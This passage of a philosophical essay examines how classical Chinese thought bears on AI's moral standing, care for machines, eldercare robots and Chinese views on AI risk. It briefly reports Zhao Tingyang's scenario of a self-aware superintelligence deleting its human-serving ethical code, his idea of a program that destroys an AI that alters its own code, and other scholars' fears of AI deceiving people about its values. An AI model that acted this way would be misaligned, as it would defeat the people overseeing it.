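Zhanran did not conclude that a tile can seek to become a Buddha. *AI·佛性·倫理* (Moro 2020), an article on AI, Buddha-nature and ethics, notes that Chinese Tiantai authors denied that plants attain Buddhahood by their own efforts, and that the Japanese monk Annen had to reinterpret their writings to reach the opposite conclusion. Whether a robot could seek awakening matters because a being that can do so has something to gain or lose, while one that merely shares in ultimate reality may not.

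Moro also discusses Mori Masahiro, a pioneer of Japanese robotics who holds that robots have Buddha-nature. Mori's Zen teacher told him that machines are awakened from the start and that only humans are deluded. If so, people should honor machines, but people are the ones who need the practice and benefit from it. Moro infers that the human is still the one with moral standing.

### The gardener and the well-sweep

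The best-known classical attack on machines is in chapter 12 of the *Zhuangzi*, which most scholars attribute to later followers rather than Zhuangzi himself. The Chinese Text Project's *Heaven and Earth* gives the story in Chinese and in Legge's translation. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man laboriously carrying water from a well in a jar to his vegetables. Zigong recommends a well-sweep, a wooden lever, weighted at the back, that can water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener gets angry, then laughs. He says his teacher taught him that people who have machines will have machine business, and people who have machine business will have a machine heart, which Legge translates as "a scheming mind". Such a heart loses its simplicity and grows restless, and the dao will not stay in it. The gardener already knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it.

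The gardener objects to what the habit of getting more done with less effort does to a person, not to well-sweeps breaking, draining the well or putting other gardeners out of work. A perfectly safe and obedient AI system would not satisfy him, and he might even think it worse than a dangerous one, because people would use it more.

But the gardener owns a jar and has dug channels for the water. In the translation in *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi*, he has also dug a tunnel down to the well. He therefore accepts some technology, but he never explains how he decides what to refuse. Zigong is so shaken by his speech that he walks thirty *li*, around ten miles, before he recovers, and he decides that the man's virtue is complete. In Legge's version, however, Confucius says that the gardener only pretends to practice the arts of the earliest age, and that he regulates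 what is inside himself but not what is outside. Confucius adds that someone who had really returned to simplicity could live at ease among ordinary people. Perhaps such a person could use a well-sweep without getting a machine heart.

The same chapter opens by giving skill a respectable place. It puts skill within practical affairs, affairs within what is right, what is right within virtue, virtue within the dao and the dao within heaven. In *“物物而不物於物”*, Lu Jun (2025) reads the *Zhuangzi* as a warning about AI and adds two craftsmen from other chapters whose skill reaches the dao. Cook Ding carves an ox by following its natural lines. Before making a bell stand, the woodworker Qing fasts until his mind is still and he has stopped thinking about rewards.

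Both men use blades, so the *Zhuangzi* as a whole can hardly be against tools. But these stories support the use of AI less than they seem to. Ding practiced for years before he could carve that way, and Qing had to fast before he could see the stand in the tree. Someone who asks a chatbot to design a bell stand gets a design without any such preparation.

### Dao and vessel

Chapter 12 of part one of the *Great Treatise* calls what is above form the dao and what is below form the vessel. Legge's *Text of Confucianism Part 02* translates the dao here as "an ideal method" and the vessel as "a definite thing". A boat is a vessel in this sense, and the way of boats, including how they float and how a good sailor handles them, belongs to the dao.

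Later thinkers disagreed about whether concrete things depend on the dao or the dao depends on them. Wang Fuzhi (1619–1692) argued that there was no dao of archery before bows and arrows existed, and no dao of driving before carts and horses. If he was right, the classics contain no dao of AI, and people will have to work one out as they live with the systems.

The pair of vessel and dao is central to Hui's notion of "cosmotechnics", the claim that a culture's techniques join its moral order to its cosmic order. The way people make things connects their idea of how the world is arranged with their idea of how to live well in it. In Hui's *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, the relation between vessel and dao characterizes Chinese thinking about technology. An interview, Hui and Gardels, *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, gives the example of medicine. Traditional Chinese doctors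 try to restore harmony in the body, which they describe in the same terms that cosmologists used for the universe, such as yin and yang. Modern Western doctors, on Hui's account, treat the body as a mechanism.

Hui thinks that for the past 150 years China's modernizers have adopted a Western view of technology as a means of dominating everything else. According to *Varieties of Technological Experience* in Issues in Science and Technology, Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, believed that science was essentially universal and looked for hidden links between Chinese and European inventions. Hui looks instead for differences and hopes they will lead to several technological futures rather than one.

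Gardels asked what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, since its main products so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and a surveillance state. Hui answered that a better social credit algorithm or better 5G would be more of the same global technology, and that China would need a new framework for what the West calls progress. People joke that this means Daoist robots. Hui takes the joke as an invitation to think, but doesn't describe what such a robot would be.

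That gap has drawn serious criticism. *Technology After Hegemony*, the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of Hui's later book on art, complains that the book has too few examples to make the project's aim clear, and asks how it can avoid a new cultural essentialism, the habit of assigning each culture a fixed character. The reviewer does recount one good example from Hui. At a workshop on web standards, a European programmer proposed arranging all objects like a family tree. Chinese and Japanese participants pointed out that their languages have different words for paternal and maternal relatives, so the model would not work for them as it stood.

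A few more cases like that would help much. Without them, a "Chinese" cosmotechnics has to draw its content from generalizations about Chinese thought, and the classics disagree too much to support any. The gardener, Zigong and the bronze-workers who measured out tin for arrowheads were all Chinese, but they approached technology differently. Hui admits to oversimplifying, and says the aim is to take over technology from a local point of view, not to return to tradition. This is a fair answer, but it means that a new design will have to be judged on its merits, whatever tradition it comes from.

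### From one order to care for machines

None of these authors argued that people have duties to machines. A modern writer could build such an argument out of what they wrote:

1. All things belong to one order.
2. People owe care to whatever belongs to that order.
3. AI systems are among the things that belong to it.
4. So people owe care to AI systems.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Zhang Zai and Zhanran would each have accepted the first premise in his own way, and the third is hard to deny once tiles and carts are included. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on the second.

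One objection is that if belonging is enough to be owed care, people also owe care to halberds, smallpox and computer viruses, which are software just as AI systems are. Moro sees a similar problem with Buddha-nature. If every existing thing has moral standing, the standing of AI is no longer a special question, and the doctrine can't help answer it. Moro also borrows a complaint from the philosopher Morioka Masahiro, who says that people with romantic views of nature look for harmony and forget that life and nature are also sources of evil.

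The best reply is that care has to fit its object. Xunzi wanted each thing to obtain what was appropriate for it, and Wang Yangming allowed for unequal care when interests conflict. A soldier cares for a halberd by keeping it sharp and locked up. Caring for a world that has smallpox means keeping the virus contained in a freezer or destroying it. This reply saves the second premise but makes it much less informative, because appropriate care for an AI system might mean legal protection, regular maintenance or an off switch.

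A second difficulty is that even if all things are connected, it does not follow that we ought to preserve them all. A tumor is connected to the patient, but nobody infers that the surgeon should spare it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that moralists tend to slide in this way from what is the case to what ought to be.

A neo-Confucian has a good answer. As Tucker explains in *Confucian Cosmology and Ecological Ethics*, the neo-Confucian term *li* (理), meaning pattern or principle, is both descriptive and normative. Understanding a thing's pattern includes understanding how it should go. On this view, the first premise already includes a norm, so the duty of care doesn't have to be added separately. But this answer works only for people who believe that the universe contains such patterns, so an engineer who takes "one order" to mean the laws of physics can't use it.

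If Zhu Xi's example of the chair is a guide, the pattern of a made thing has to do with its use, so a machine "ought" to work well for the people who use it. Even a believer may be surprised that this is close to what advocates of beneficial AI already wanted.

Putting AI in the same order as rivers may also seem odd, because AI isn't natural. In chapter 17 of the *Zhuangzi*, the god of the northern sea says that oxen and horses have four feet because of heaven, while the halter on the horse and the ring through the ox's nose come from humans. AI looks much more like the halter. Lu takes a middle position, arguing that AI rests on mathematics, physics and the structure of language, which people did not invent at will, but that it is not natural, because human purposes shape its design and use.

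The argument's third premise requires only that AI be among the ten thousand things, and the classics count vessels among them. The philosopher Migle Laukyte, whom Moro discusses, argues that most dog breeds are largely the work of humans, so an environmental ethics that excluded everything people have altered would have to exclude dogs. She is right that human origin doesn't settle the matter, but breeders, unlike programmers, started with an animal that already had a life of its own. A writer who says that naturalness is irrelevant can't also argue that AI deserves respect because nature does.

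The *Kaogongji* suggests asking whether an AI system's builders have respected the season, the place and the materials, which is a more practical question than whether the system is natural. A data center that takes its cooling water from a valley in drought fails this test, however skilled its engineers are.

The last problem is that a good person's regret over the broken tile might show that the tile has moral standing, or only that the person is good. Someone who winces at a torn book isn't usually thinking of the book's interests. The same doubt applies to Mori's robots, since on Moro's reading people's respect for them is a form of human self-improvement.

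One could reply that regret has to be about something. If nothing bad happened when the tile broke, the regret would be a mistake, and Wang does not present the good person as mistaken. He would probably also have rejected the choice between the tile's standing and the person's virtue, because he holds that the tile and the person are one body, so damage to the tile is in a way damage to oneself. This is the best defense the texts offer, but it requires the strong kind of unity that many people today find hard to believe. Without that unity, the regret may be about waste or the work that went into the tile, and neither requires the tile to matter for its own sake.

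A theory that bases moral standing on relationships might do better than one based on regret, but it would be a modern theory. On its own, Wang's passage supports only the claim that a decent person doesn't smash machines for fun and feels some regret when a good one ends up as scrap. It doesn't establish whether switching a machine off is wrong.

### A robot for an aging parent

Suppose an 84-year-old woman with a bad hip lives alone in a village. Her daughter works in a city several hours away and is thinking of buying a robot that can lift her mother out of bed, bring her pills and chat with her in the evenings.

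A reader of the *Kaogongji* would first consider the mother's body and her house. The bed may be too low for the robot's arms, the bathroom may be too narrow, and the robot may not understand the local dialect. A machine that did well in a laboratory in Shenzhen can fail in the village, just as the orange tree fails north of the Huai. The reader would judge the robot's harmony by whether the mother has bruises after a month. The *Great Treatise* would support buying the robot, because it would let her cross the room as boats let people cross water that had stopped them. If she fell, though, the people who built or used the robot would be to blame, according to the passage about the falcon.

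Chapter 22 of the *Doctrine of the Mean* suggests a different worry. The daughter should help her mother realize her nature, which includes the things she can still do. If the mother can walk to the kitchen with an arm to lean on, a robot that carries her there keeps her from doing something she still can. Xunzi would have had little patience with laments about old age and would have told the daughter to use whatever works. But he also thought that each party has its own job, and being a daughter is a job a robot can't take over.

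Wang Yangming's passage applies to the robot too. If the house caught fire, the daughter would save her mother and leave the robot, though she might regret its loss afterward. A reader of Zhanran could agree that the robot has Buddha-nature but would have to say the same of the bed and the bedroom wall, so Buddha-nature would not be a reason to treat the robot as a member of the family.

The gardener would refuse to buy the robot and would lift the old woman himself. His example is weakest here, because he was watering his own vegetables and his principles made extra work only for him. If the daughter insists on doing all the lifting and hurts her back, her mother suffers too. But his fear about the machine heart still applies to the daughter. Once the robot takes over in the evenings, she may begin to think of each visit as a chore she could avoid.

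A remark in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, probably fits this case better than any of the passages about machines. Confucius complained that people in his day thought they were good children if they kept their parents fed (2.7). People feed their dogs and horses too, he said, and without respect he could not see the difference. The robot can do the feeding, but whether the daughter is a good child will depend on what she does with the time it saves her.

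## What do Chinese thinkers conclude about AI from the ideal?

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, a Noema essay, Bing Song mainly argues that Chinese thought makes people calmer about AI. But Song also reports that Confucians seem to be the most alarmed of China's philosophers, because robots that look after old people threaten the family ties at the center of Confucian ethics. Other Chinese thinkers start from many of the same classics and conclude that nobody should build the most advanced AI, that machines need a heart, or that AI must remain a tool.

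### Song's two conclusions

Song begins with the trinity of heaven, earth and humans, which she traces to the *Book of Changes*. In this trinity, humans are part of nature and flourish only if they follow its laws. They have a unique ability to learn from nature and to help heaven and earth flourish, but they should use it with respect and awe. She thinks the unity is even more prominent in Daoism, and quotes a line from Laozi, its legendary founder, in which humans take their law from the earth, the earth from heaven, and heaven from the dao. Buddhists give humans even less priority because they regard all sentient beings as equal. Song infers that none of the three traditions puts humans in a supreme position.

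She concludes that AI is not a "natural" development, so people who value the unity of humans and nature should guide it, and sometimes suppress it, out of respect for natural ways of life. She also concludes that AI need not cause panic, because humans have always lived with beings more capable than themselves in some ways. To a Daoist, whose world is full of immortals, AI could be just another super-being. She reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars have started to think of AI systems as possible companions or friends.

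The case for suppressing AI assumes that humans belong to nature and AI does not, while the case for welcoming it assumes that humans do not rank above everything else. The second case works only if AI's artificial origin doesn't matter much. Song's later lecture slides at the University of Tokyo start with "metaphysical oneness", and if everything is one in that sense, it is harder to argue that AI doesn't belong. Someone could still hold both views, for instance by welcoming an AI tutor and banning an AI spouse. But Song doesn't explain which systems to welcome and which to suppress, and "natural ways of life" is a poor test on its own because it would count against much of medicine.

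The premise about supremacy is also less secure than Song suggests. Xunzi wrote that humans are the most precious beings under heaven because they have a sense of what is right in addition to qi, life and awareness. He added that they are weaker than oxen and slower than horses but make use of both because they can form communities. Humans can rank above everything else on earth even if, as Song could reply, they still have to follow heaven. Her other two sources don't clearly help AI either. If AI were added to Laozi's chain, it would presumably take its law from humans, whose writing it learns from, and so rank below them. The equality of sentient beings covers a chatbot only if it can feel.

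Song also emphasizes self-cultivation. In all three traditions, she writes, a good society begins with individuals who examine and improve themselves, so people must become more ethical before they can create morally sound AI. Tang Shiqi, who heads the School of International Studies at Peking University, takes a similar view in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026). He describes AI as a mirror of human intelligence and expects the deceit, hatred and war among people to affect how it thinks. He wants people to build humane relations with one another, and then to live with AI as an assistant, partner and constructive critic.

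Self-cultivation takes a lifetime, but companies release new models every few months. If good AI required good people first, the natural conclusion would be to stop building AI, and neither Song nor Tang concludes that.

### The philosophers of *Intelligence and Wisdom*

Song edited the best-known collection on the subject, *Intelligence and Wisdom*. According to the Berggruen Institute's announcement, it grew out of meetings between Chinese AI scientists and philosophers that began in late 2017. The institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes one meeting at which the scientists gave technical answers to the philosophers' questions. The Chinese edition appeared in March 2020 with 17 contributors. The English edition of 2021 is shorter, with nine chapters and an introduction by Song.

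The chapter titles suggest several views of AI. Yao Zhongqiu called his *人工智能，吾与也*, roughly "AI is my companion", adapting Zhang Zai's line about all things being his companions. Zhao Tingyang warned of a dangerous gamble. *New Book*, a notice on a blog about Chinese philosophy, lists the full English contents, which do not include Yao's chapter. In the chapters listed, Robin R. Wang asks whether a machine can "flow like Dao", Fei Gai also writes on Daoism, and Fenghe Liu looks to "great wisdom" for answers to human suffering, the central concern of Buddhism.

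Chenyang Li, another contributor, largely gives up the idea that humans are special. Copernicus moved the earth from the center of the universe, Darwin explained humans as a product of evolution, and now AI is ending the human monopoly on high intelligence. Li thinks Daoists are better prepared than many other philosophers to accept this. But he disagrees with the gardener in the *Zhuangzi* who refused to use the well-sweep. Li thinks the gardener's simplicity would be worth protecting only if it were essential to being human, and he doubts that humans have an essence.

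To work out how people should treat AI, Li turns to Mencius, who distinguished affection for one's parents, care for people in general, and a milder valuing of things. Li would initially put AI in the last category, with animals. But some AI systems make decisions with moral consequences, so he argues that people should extend to them some of the care they owe to other people. He believes this gives Confucians an advantage over followers of Kant, whose theory would force them either to admit AI as a full equal or to exclude it.

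Li also uses the classics to advise designers. Mencius thought that humans are born with a heart that cannot bear others' suffering, so a robot that nurses patients might have an overriding rule against hurting anyone. Xunzi thought that people become moral by learning society's norms, so a driverless car might simply follow rules. Li bases both approaches on the principle that advanced AI's primary goal must be to benefit humanity, which any advocate of beneficial AI could endorse.

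Someone can therefore deny that humans have a unique essence and still put human purposes first. But the combination is uncomfortable, because if some AI systems deserve part of the care that people deserve, building them to serve us looks a little like breeding servants. Li could appeal to Mencius again, since graded love allows people to favor those closest to them. However, being allowed to favor her own children doesn't give a mother the right to design her neighbors' children to do her housework.

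D'Ambrosio (2023), in *AI Ethics Beyond the Anglo-Analytic Approach*, also uses classical Chinese thought to make AI more humanistic. D'Ambrosio complains that AI researchers tend to consult philosophers who, like them, treat emotions and ethics as things to calculate. On this view, the Chinese emphasis on relationships and change would help people make sense of conflict and complexity instead of reducing them to data.

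### Green AI

The clearest practical use of the ideal is in addressing AI's effects on the environment. *The Harmony between "Unity of Heaven and Man" and "Instrumental Rationality"*, a paper on the journals site of South China Normal University, starts from the environmental risks of generative AI. Some developers have proposed "green AI", and governments have put green ideas into policy. The paper argues that these steps are not enough and that green values have to become part of the culture in which people develop AI.

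The paper criticizes instrumental rationality, which means looking for efficient means to an end without asking whether the end is good. Suppose an engineer halves the electricity a chatbot needs for each answer, and the cheaper service then attracts four times as many questions. The engineer has done an excellent job by this standard, but total consumption has doubled. The paper proposes combining efficiency with the unity of heaven and humanity in an "ecological rationality". The ideal contributes dialectical thinking, an ecological ethic and a view of the world as an organic whole.

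The change should reach people's thinking, their institutions and their behavior. The paper argues that green values should guide how institutions govern AI, and it criticizes regulating after the event. A planning office could act on this by requiring figures for a data center's water and electricity use before approving the site. Ordinary environmental law could require the same figures without appealing to the ideal. The ideal adds something only if officials who believe in it apply such rules more seriously than officials who don't. That is possible, but the fate of China's forests is a reason not to count on it.

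Tian here means nature, so the paper can leave aside whether AI is a companion, because the software's moral standing doesn't affect how much water a data center uses.

### Zhao Tingyang and the Monkey King

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, opposes giving AI human values, which is close to what alignment usually aims at. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding compares him to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Zhao (2019) argues in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger comes from self-consciousness rather than ability. He thinks a program that beats everyone at the board game Go threatens nobody, but a system that could reflect on its own rules and rewrite them might do anything. Such a system would be most dangerous, he argues, if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility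 arises from these.

Zhao argues that people hold conflicting values, so an AI that adopted one set would oppose everyone who held another. He adds that an AI with emotions would probably make human conflicts worse. A self-aware superintelligence would pursue its own interests, so it would probably treat a code of ethics that served only humans as a virus and delete it. Zhao concludes that the best we can hope for is a superintelligence with no desires, emotions or values. He compares such a mind to Buddha-nature and to the line "I have lost myself" in the *Zhuangzi*, where he takes the lost self to consist of preferences and prejudices.

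Zhao later put the point more harshly in a 2025 talk, a passage of which nfultz (2026) reposted in English on an online forum. He warns that alignment risks suicide for the human species. Humans, he says, are selfish, greedy and cruel, whereas AI has no selfish genes and so is closer to the legendary creature whose nature is good.

Zhao is right that "human values" include some terrible ones, but people who work on alignment don't have to copy the average human, any more than parents have to teach their children every habit in the family. He also expects a superintelligence to delete its ethical code because the code limits its freedom, but a mind without desires would not care about its freedom. The machine would have a motive to delete the code only if self-awareness brought desires with it, and in that case leaving out human values would not keep it harmless.

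Zhao might answer that both possibilities are reasons not to build such a machine. His main conclusion is that people should not develop technology capable of destroying the human species or civilization. He draws it from the idea of *shengsheng* (生生), the continued flourishing of life, in the *Book of Changes*, where Song also finds the trinity. Zhao takes *shengsheng* to be the purpose of everything the ancients made, from ploughs to writing, so an invention that could end human life would defeat that purpose.

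If someone builds a superintelligence anyway, Zhao wants minimum conditions for safety. One is nearly unlimited energy, so that humans and machines don't compete for it. He also once proposed, as a thought experiment he has since abandoned, a program that would destroy the AI if it tried to alter its own code. He admitted even then that this might fail, and that the only sure method was to prohibit all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. Since no country can enforce such a ban alone, he connects it with his political theory of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), a world system that would serve everyone's shared interests. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, Zhou explains that Zhao thinks only such a system can manage the world's technological risks. This makes the ban hard to achieve, because countries that can't agree to stop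 building superintelligence are unlikely to agree first on a new political order.

Zhao retells part of *Journey to the West*, a classic Chinese novel in which the gods can't control the Monkey King, an indestructible immortal. They lock him under a mountain and still fear him, and he stops being a threat only when he becomes a Buddha. Zhao concludes that humans would be reckless to create an AI like him. The Daoists Song describes might see the Monkey King as one more super-being to live with.

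Song and Zhao both dislike human arrogance. Zhao criticizes the modern belief that humans can define and remake themselves like gods, which he thinks drives the development of AI. But his view is still human-centered in that he wants humans to decide. He says even a kindly superintelligence would be a disaster, because humans would lose control over their own existence. He wants people to be humble enough not to build such a machine, while Song applies the same humility to living with one.

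Some of Zhao's technical claims have turned out to be wrong. He expected a machine asked for the last digit of pi to keep calculating forever, but today's chatbots reply that there isn't one. His argument can still hold, because it depends on whether people could create a self-aware superintelligence, and progress in AI hardly makes that less likely.

### A heart for machines

Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants to do almost exactly what Zhao fears. In *以中国之思想，创世界之科技*, an essay for the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, Zhu (2026) describes his project as setting up a heart for machines. The Chinese word for heart, *xin* (心), also means mind and covers both feeling and judgment. He borrows a phrase from Wang Yangming about extending one's innate knowledge of the good, and hopes developers will move from AI driven by data to AI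 driven by values.

Zhu describes any agent, whether a person or a civilization, mathematically, using two sets of functions. U, for utility, stands for pattern or principle and covers scientific models and social norms. V, for value, stands for the heart and covers what the agent judges to be good for itself, other people, the nation and humanity. He thinks China has learned its modern science from the West but kept its own values, and that the present tension between China and the West comes from V.

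His institute has tried this out on an AI agent called Tongtong. It began in a simulated small room, then moved to a family of six, a kindergarten and a town. Zhu says that after three versions in almost two years, it has the mental level of a preschool child. He reports that it started with its own values, learned to understand other people's, and then formed collective ones.

This is an attempt to build what most of the philosophers only discuss, but it doesn't resolve Zhao's concern. Preschool children learn to share partly because adults are bigger and can take the toy away, so Tongtong's progress doesn't show how a system would behave once it was more capable than everyone around it. Zhu would probably reply that large numbers of agents with their own values are coming anyway, so people should teach them good ones. The two men therefore differ partly over whether anyone can still prevent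 such agents from being built.

Zhao's question about whose values to install is also a problem for Zhu, who wants AI to respect each country's own values. AI systems with Chinese values and those with American values might conflict as much as the governments that approved them.

Zhu's essay does not use the phrase "the unity of heaven and humanity". Instead, he quotes Liang Shuming's view that Western science addresses the relation between humans and nature, while Chinese thought addresses the relations among people. Song claims nearly the opposite, that Chinese thought offers a distinctive relation to nature. Liang's contrast is surely too sharp, as Xunzi's advice about forests and fishponds shows. But if Zhu is even roughly right, AI developers could learn more from Chinese tradition about manners and trust than about nature. Zhu recommends that people and machines learn from "harmony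 without uniformity" and "people first", though the second slogan fits poorly with the claim that humans are not supreme.

### The butcher and the smart knife

Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks the most serious problem is that people are becoming like machines, and he worries less about the reverse. Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI?*, a newsletter on Chinese thinkers, quotes Liu on this and connects his remark with the gardener's fear of a machine heart. Liu may have in mind someone like a delivery rider who follows an app's route and pace all day, without time to choose either.

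Wang and Zhang (2026), who teach philosophy at Dalian University of Technology, develop a similar worry in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*. They imagine that someone offers Cook Ding, the butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a smart knife that can detect every joint in an ox and cut it perfectly. The knife does a better job than Ding, but it is expensive to make, power and repair, and people would have to send cattle from everywhere to one central plant to keep it in use. Ding would also lose work that is good for his body and mind.

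Wang and Zhang use this to separate a small dao, which concerns only the butcher, the knife and the ox, from a great one, which also includes society, the environment, ethics and health. The great dao should guide technique. This is sensible, but much of their case against the knife would no longer apply if it became cheap and used little power, though Ding would still lose his skilled work. They also don't mention that most people who cut up cattle for a living work on a production line and might be glad to stop doing the cutting themselves.

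They link "following nature" with "putting people first". By nature they mean both natural laws and human nature, including the senses, feelings and contact with others. They argue that an invention should be banned if it harms human nature, violates dignity and damages society and the environment. A robot that cares for old people must not reduce their contact with others or give their children an excuse to neglect them. They also think people should keep a "psychological distance" from AI by remembering that it is a tool.

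Wang and Zhang agree with Song that humans should follow nature, and they arrive at a human-centered rule. The two principles fit together because much of the "nature" in their examples is human. If a medical AI saved patients but its data center dried up a river, the principles would conflict, and Wang and Zhang don't say which should take priority. Chen Yun combines the same ideas in *AI 时代的数智治理*, recommending Eastern wisdom as a remedy for modern anxiety while insisting that humans keep their role as subjects.

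Wang and Zhang are much too confident when they dismiss the fear that AI might rule humans, which they attribute to "deifying" AI. They write that AI imitates only part of the brain's left half and the slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2, so in principle it can't replace human intuition. But neural networks recognize faces quickly and without spelling out any steps, which sounds more like intuition than deliberation. An AI system also wouldn't need human intuition to do serious harm.

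### Does the ideal explain why China is calmer?

Song believes that people in China have panicked less than people in the West about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and that the tradition's denial of human supremacy is probably one reason.

The first may have been true around 2020, when her book came out, but there has been plenty of public concern since. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) asked what would happen if a superintelligence were "super-malevolent". In April, the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a panel on Capitol Hill by video to discuss AI's risks and how to govern them, China-US Focus reports. In July, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, on the risks of an age of superintelligence, with Liu Yongmou among the expert advisers.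 In September, in Guangming Daily's *AI能否真正超过人类* (2026), Zhao said that with AI the wolf had really come.

These examples show that prominent people express alarm openly, including in an official newspaper, though they don't measure how common alarm is. Chinese thinkers may also have been less calm earlier than they appeared. Song herself notes that Western-language media carried very little of what Chinese philosophers said about AI's threats, and Ding translated Zhao's essay partly to refute the idea that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics.

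As for the second claim, it isn't obvious why denying human supremacy should make anyone less afraid of extinction. A person can want to survive without believing that humans rank above other species. Someone who cares about heaven, earth and the ten thousand things may have more to fear, since an AI disaster could damage all of them. The ideal might reduce hurt pride, though. Bertrand suggests that Westerners feel threatened by AI because they think intelligence makes them human, while Confucians define humans by humaneness. But the contrast isn't complete, since Tang Shiqi writes that "we" have always believed logical thinking sets humans apart from other species.

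One example does fit Song's account. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a scientist who hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity and that humans could merge into its evolution. He was willing to be surpassed, though he acknowledged that people might meet devils instead of angels.

Other writers are harder for her to explain. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, blame anthropocentrism for the failures of value alignment and want humans and AI to be balanced as two subjects. Yet they fear that AI will deceive people about its values, take over their authority and eventually colonize them. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also looks beyond alignment, to a "value symbiosis" based on mutual benefit and recognition. Wang and Zhang put people first but don't fear AI rule.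 These few writers can't show what a whole country feels, but among them, giving up human supremacy is only weakly linked to feeling calm about AI.

Song also says that human-centered thinking is still widespread in rapidly industrializing China. If so, a lack of such thinking can't explain why the general public is calm about AI, although that lack might still influence philosophers.

She gives a better explanation when she mentions that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than humans. Anyone who holds that view has little reason to be alarmed by AI, whatever their other beliefs. She also credits the *Book of Changes* with teaching that change is normal. Outside philosophy, people whose lives improved quickly along with new technology may expect further improvement, and what the government and the media emphasize could matter too.

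To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people in several countries, at the same time, what they expect AI to be able to do, how much they fear it, and whether they think humans rank above other beings. Then they could check whether Chinese respondents who reject human supremacy are less afraid than compatriots with similar incomes, trust in government and expectations of AI. Taiwan and Singapore would make useful comparisons, because many people there know the same classics but live under different governments. Researchers could also run an experiment in which half the participants read Song's essay before they answer. If the readers were less afraid, that would show the idea can reduce fear of AI in at least some people.

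## What would symbiosis of humans, nature and machines require?

The Chinese word for symbiosis, gongsheng (共生), offers writers on AI an alternative to the unity of heaven and humanity. It doesn't mention heaven, and it lets the parties stay different. Some Chinese researchers have used the idea to write rules for a society of humans, animals, plants and AI systems. A few have also tried to build small simulated agents with the kindness such a society would need.

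### Living together and being one

The German biologist Heinrich Anton de Bary coined "symbiosis" in 1878 for different organisms that live together. The term covers parasites as well as partners that help each other, so a tapeworm and its host are in symbiosis. Translators rendered it with two characters that mean roughly "together" and "living" or "growing". *Gongsheng Across Contexts* (Song and Zhan, 2024) explains that people in China and Japan then extended the word to business, medicine, diplomacy and much else.

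The combination of characters occurs more than fifty times in the *Scripture on Great Peace*, a Daoist work of the Han dynasty, where it refers to beings that arise or prosper together. But modern science gave the word much of its prestige. Liping Zhao, a microbiologist who contributed to the collection, argues that the bacteria in a person's gut should count as an organ, even though it extends into the people nearby. Song takes such findings as evidence that nobody is a self-contained individual.

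She and Zhan suggest "co-becoming" as a rough translation of gongsheng, and she warns against equating it with biological symbiosis, which implies no judgment about what is good. This warning matters for AI. An app that keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning depends on her attention as a parasite depends on its host, and the relationship could be called symbiotic in the biological sense even though it harms her.

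Song derives gongsheng partly from the unity of heaven and humanity, but the two ideas differ. Unity usually rests on a shared origin or substance, and Cheng Hao thought that heaven and humans had never been two things. Gongsheng requires at least two different things. The anthropologists Lili Lai and Judith Farquhar, also contributors to the collection, describe how Chinese doctors simmer ingredients of different flavors until they form a single medicine. The Japanese philosopher Tatsuo Inoue, whom Song quotes, thinks that partners in a symbiosis should keep some distance and have a right to be different.

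This makes gongsheng easier than oneness to apply to machines. Someone who starts from gongsheng can accept that a chatbot is utterly unlike a person and look at how each affects the other, without having to explain what the chatbot shares with heaven or with people. Gongsheng also allows a person to leave a bad partnership, whereas oneness describes a cosmos that no one can leave.

Zhan concedes that it is still an open question what a theory of co-becoming is supposed to achieve. The philosopher Jun Gong adds that Buddhists use co-becoming to describe the world of appearances, from which they hope to free themselves. So a perfect symbiosis with machines could hardly be a Buddhist's highest goal.

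Song also admits that the tradition has few resources for defending individual rights against the authorities. Even Zhuangzi's idea of freedom concerns the heart and mind. Gardels, in *The Philosophy Of Co-Becoming*, suggests borrowing from the priest and social critic Ivan Illich, who valued individual freedom within relationships of dependence. Suppose a village clinic replaces its doctor with an AI system, and one patient insists on seeing a human. Co-becoming explains why she and the clinic matter to each other, but not whether she may refuse the AI system.

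### Nine kinds of life

*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) is the fullest set of rules for a symbiotic society. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI, was also the lead author of the Beijing AI Principles and of a set of principles on AI for biodiversity conservation. The symbiosis principles do not contain the phrase *tian ren he yi* or mention Confucius, but Zeng, who had earlier drafted a set of Harmonious AI principles, has elsewhere traced the idea of harmony to Confucius. The rule that people should not do to other kinds of life what they would not want done to themselves also resembles a saying in the *Analects* (15.24).

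Zeng, Lu and Sun expect at least nine kinds of life. Humans, animals and plants exist already. The others include artificial animals, artificial plants, people enhanced by technology such as brain-computer interfaces, and "digital humans", copies of people made by uploading their minds. The last two are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans in every cognitive ability, and superintelligence, which surpasses them in every one.

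The three authors call humans, enhanced humans, digital humans, AGI and superintelligence the "human-based" core, and they leave the list open to other forms of life.

Nearly all of today's AI falls outside the list. The paper calls it "machine intelligence" and defines it as a lifeless tool that serves the living members. The principles are therefore meant to prepare for systems that may come later. They fall into three groups.

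| Who must follow them | Principles |
|---|---|
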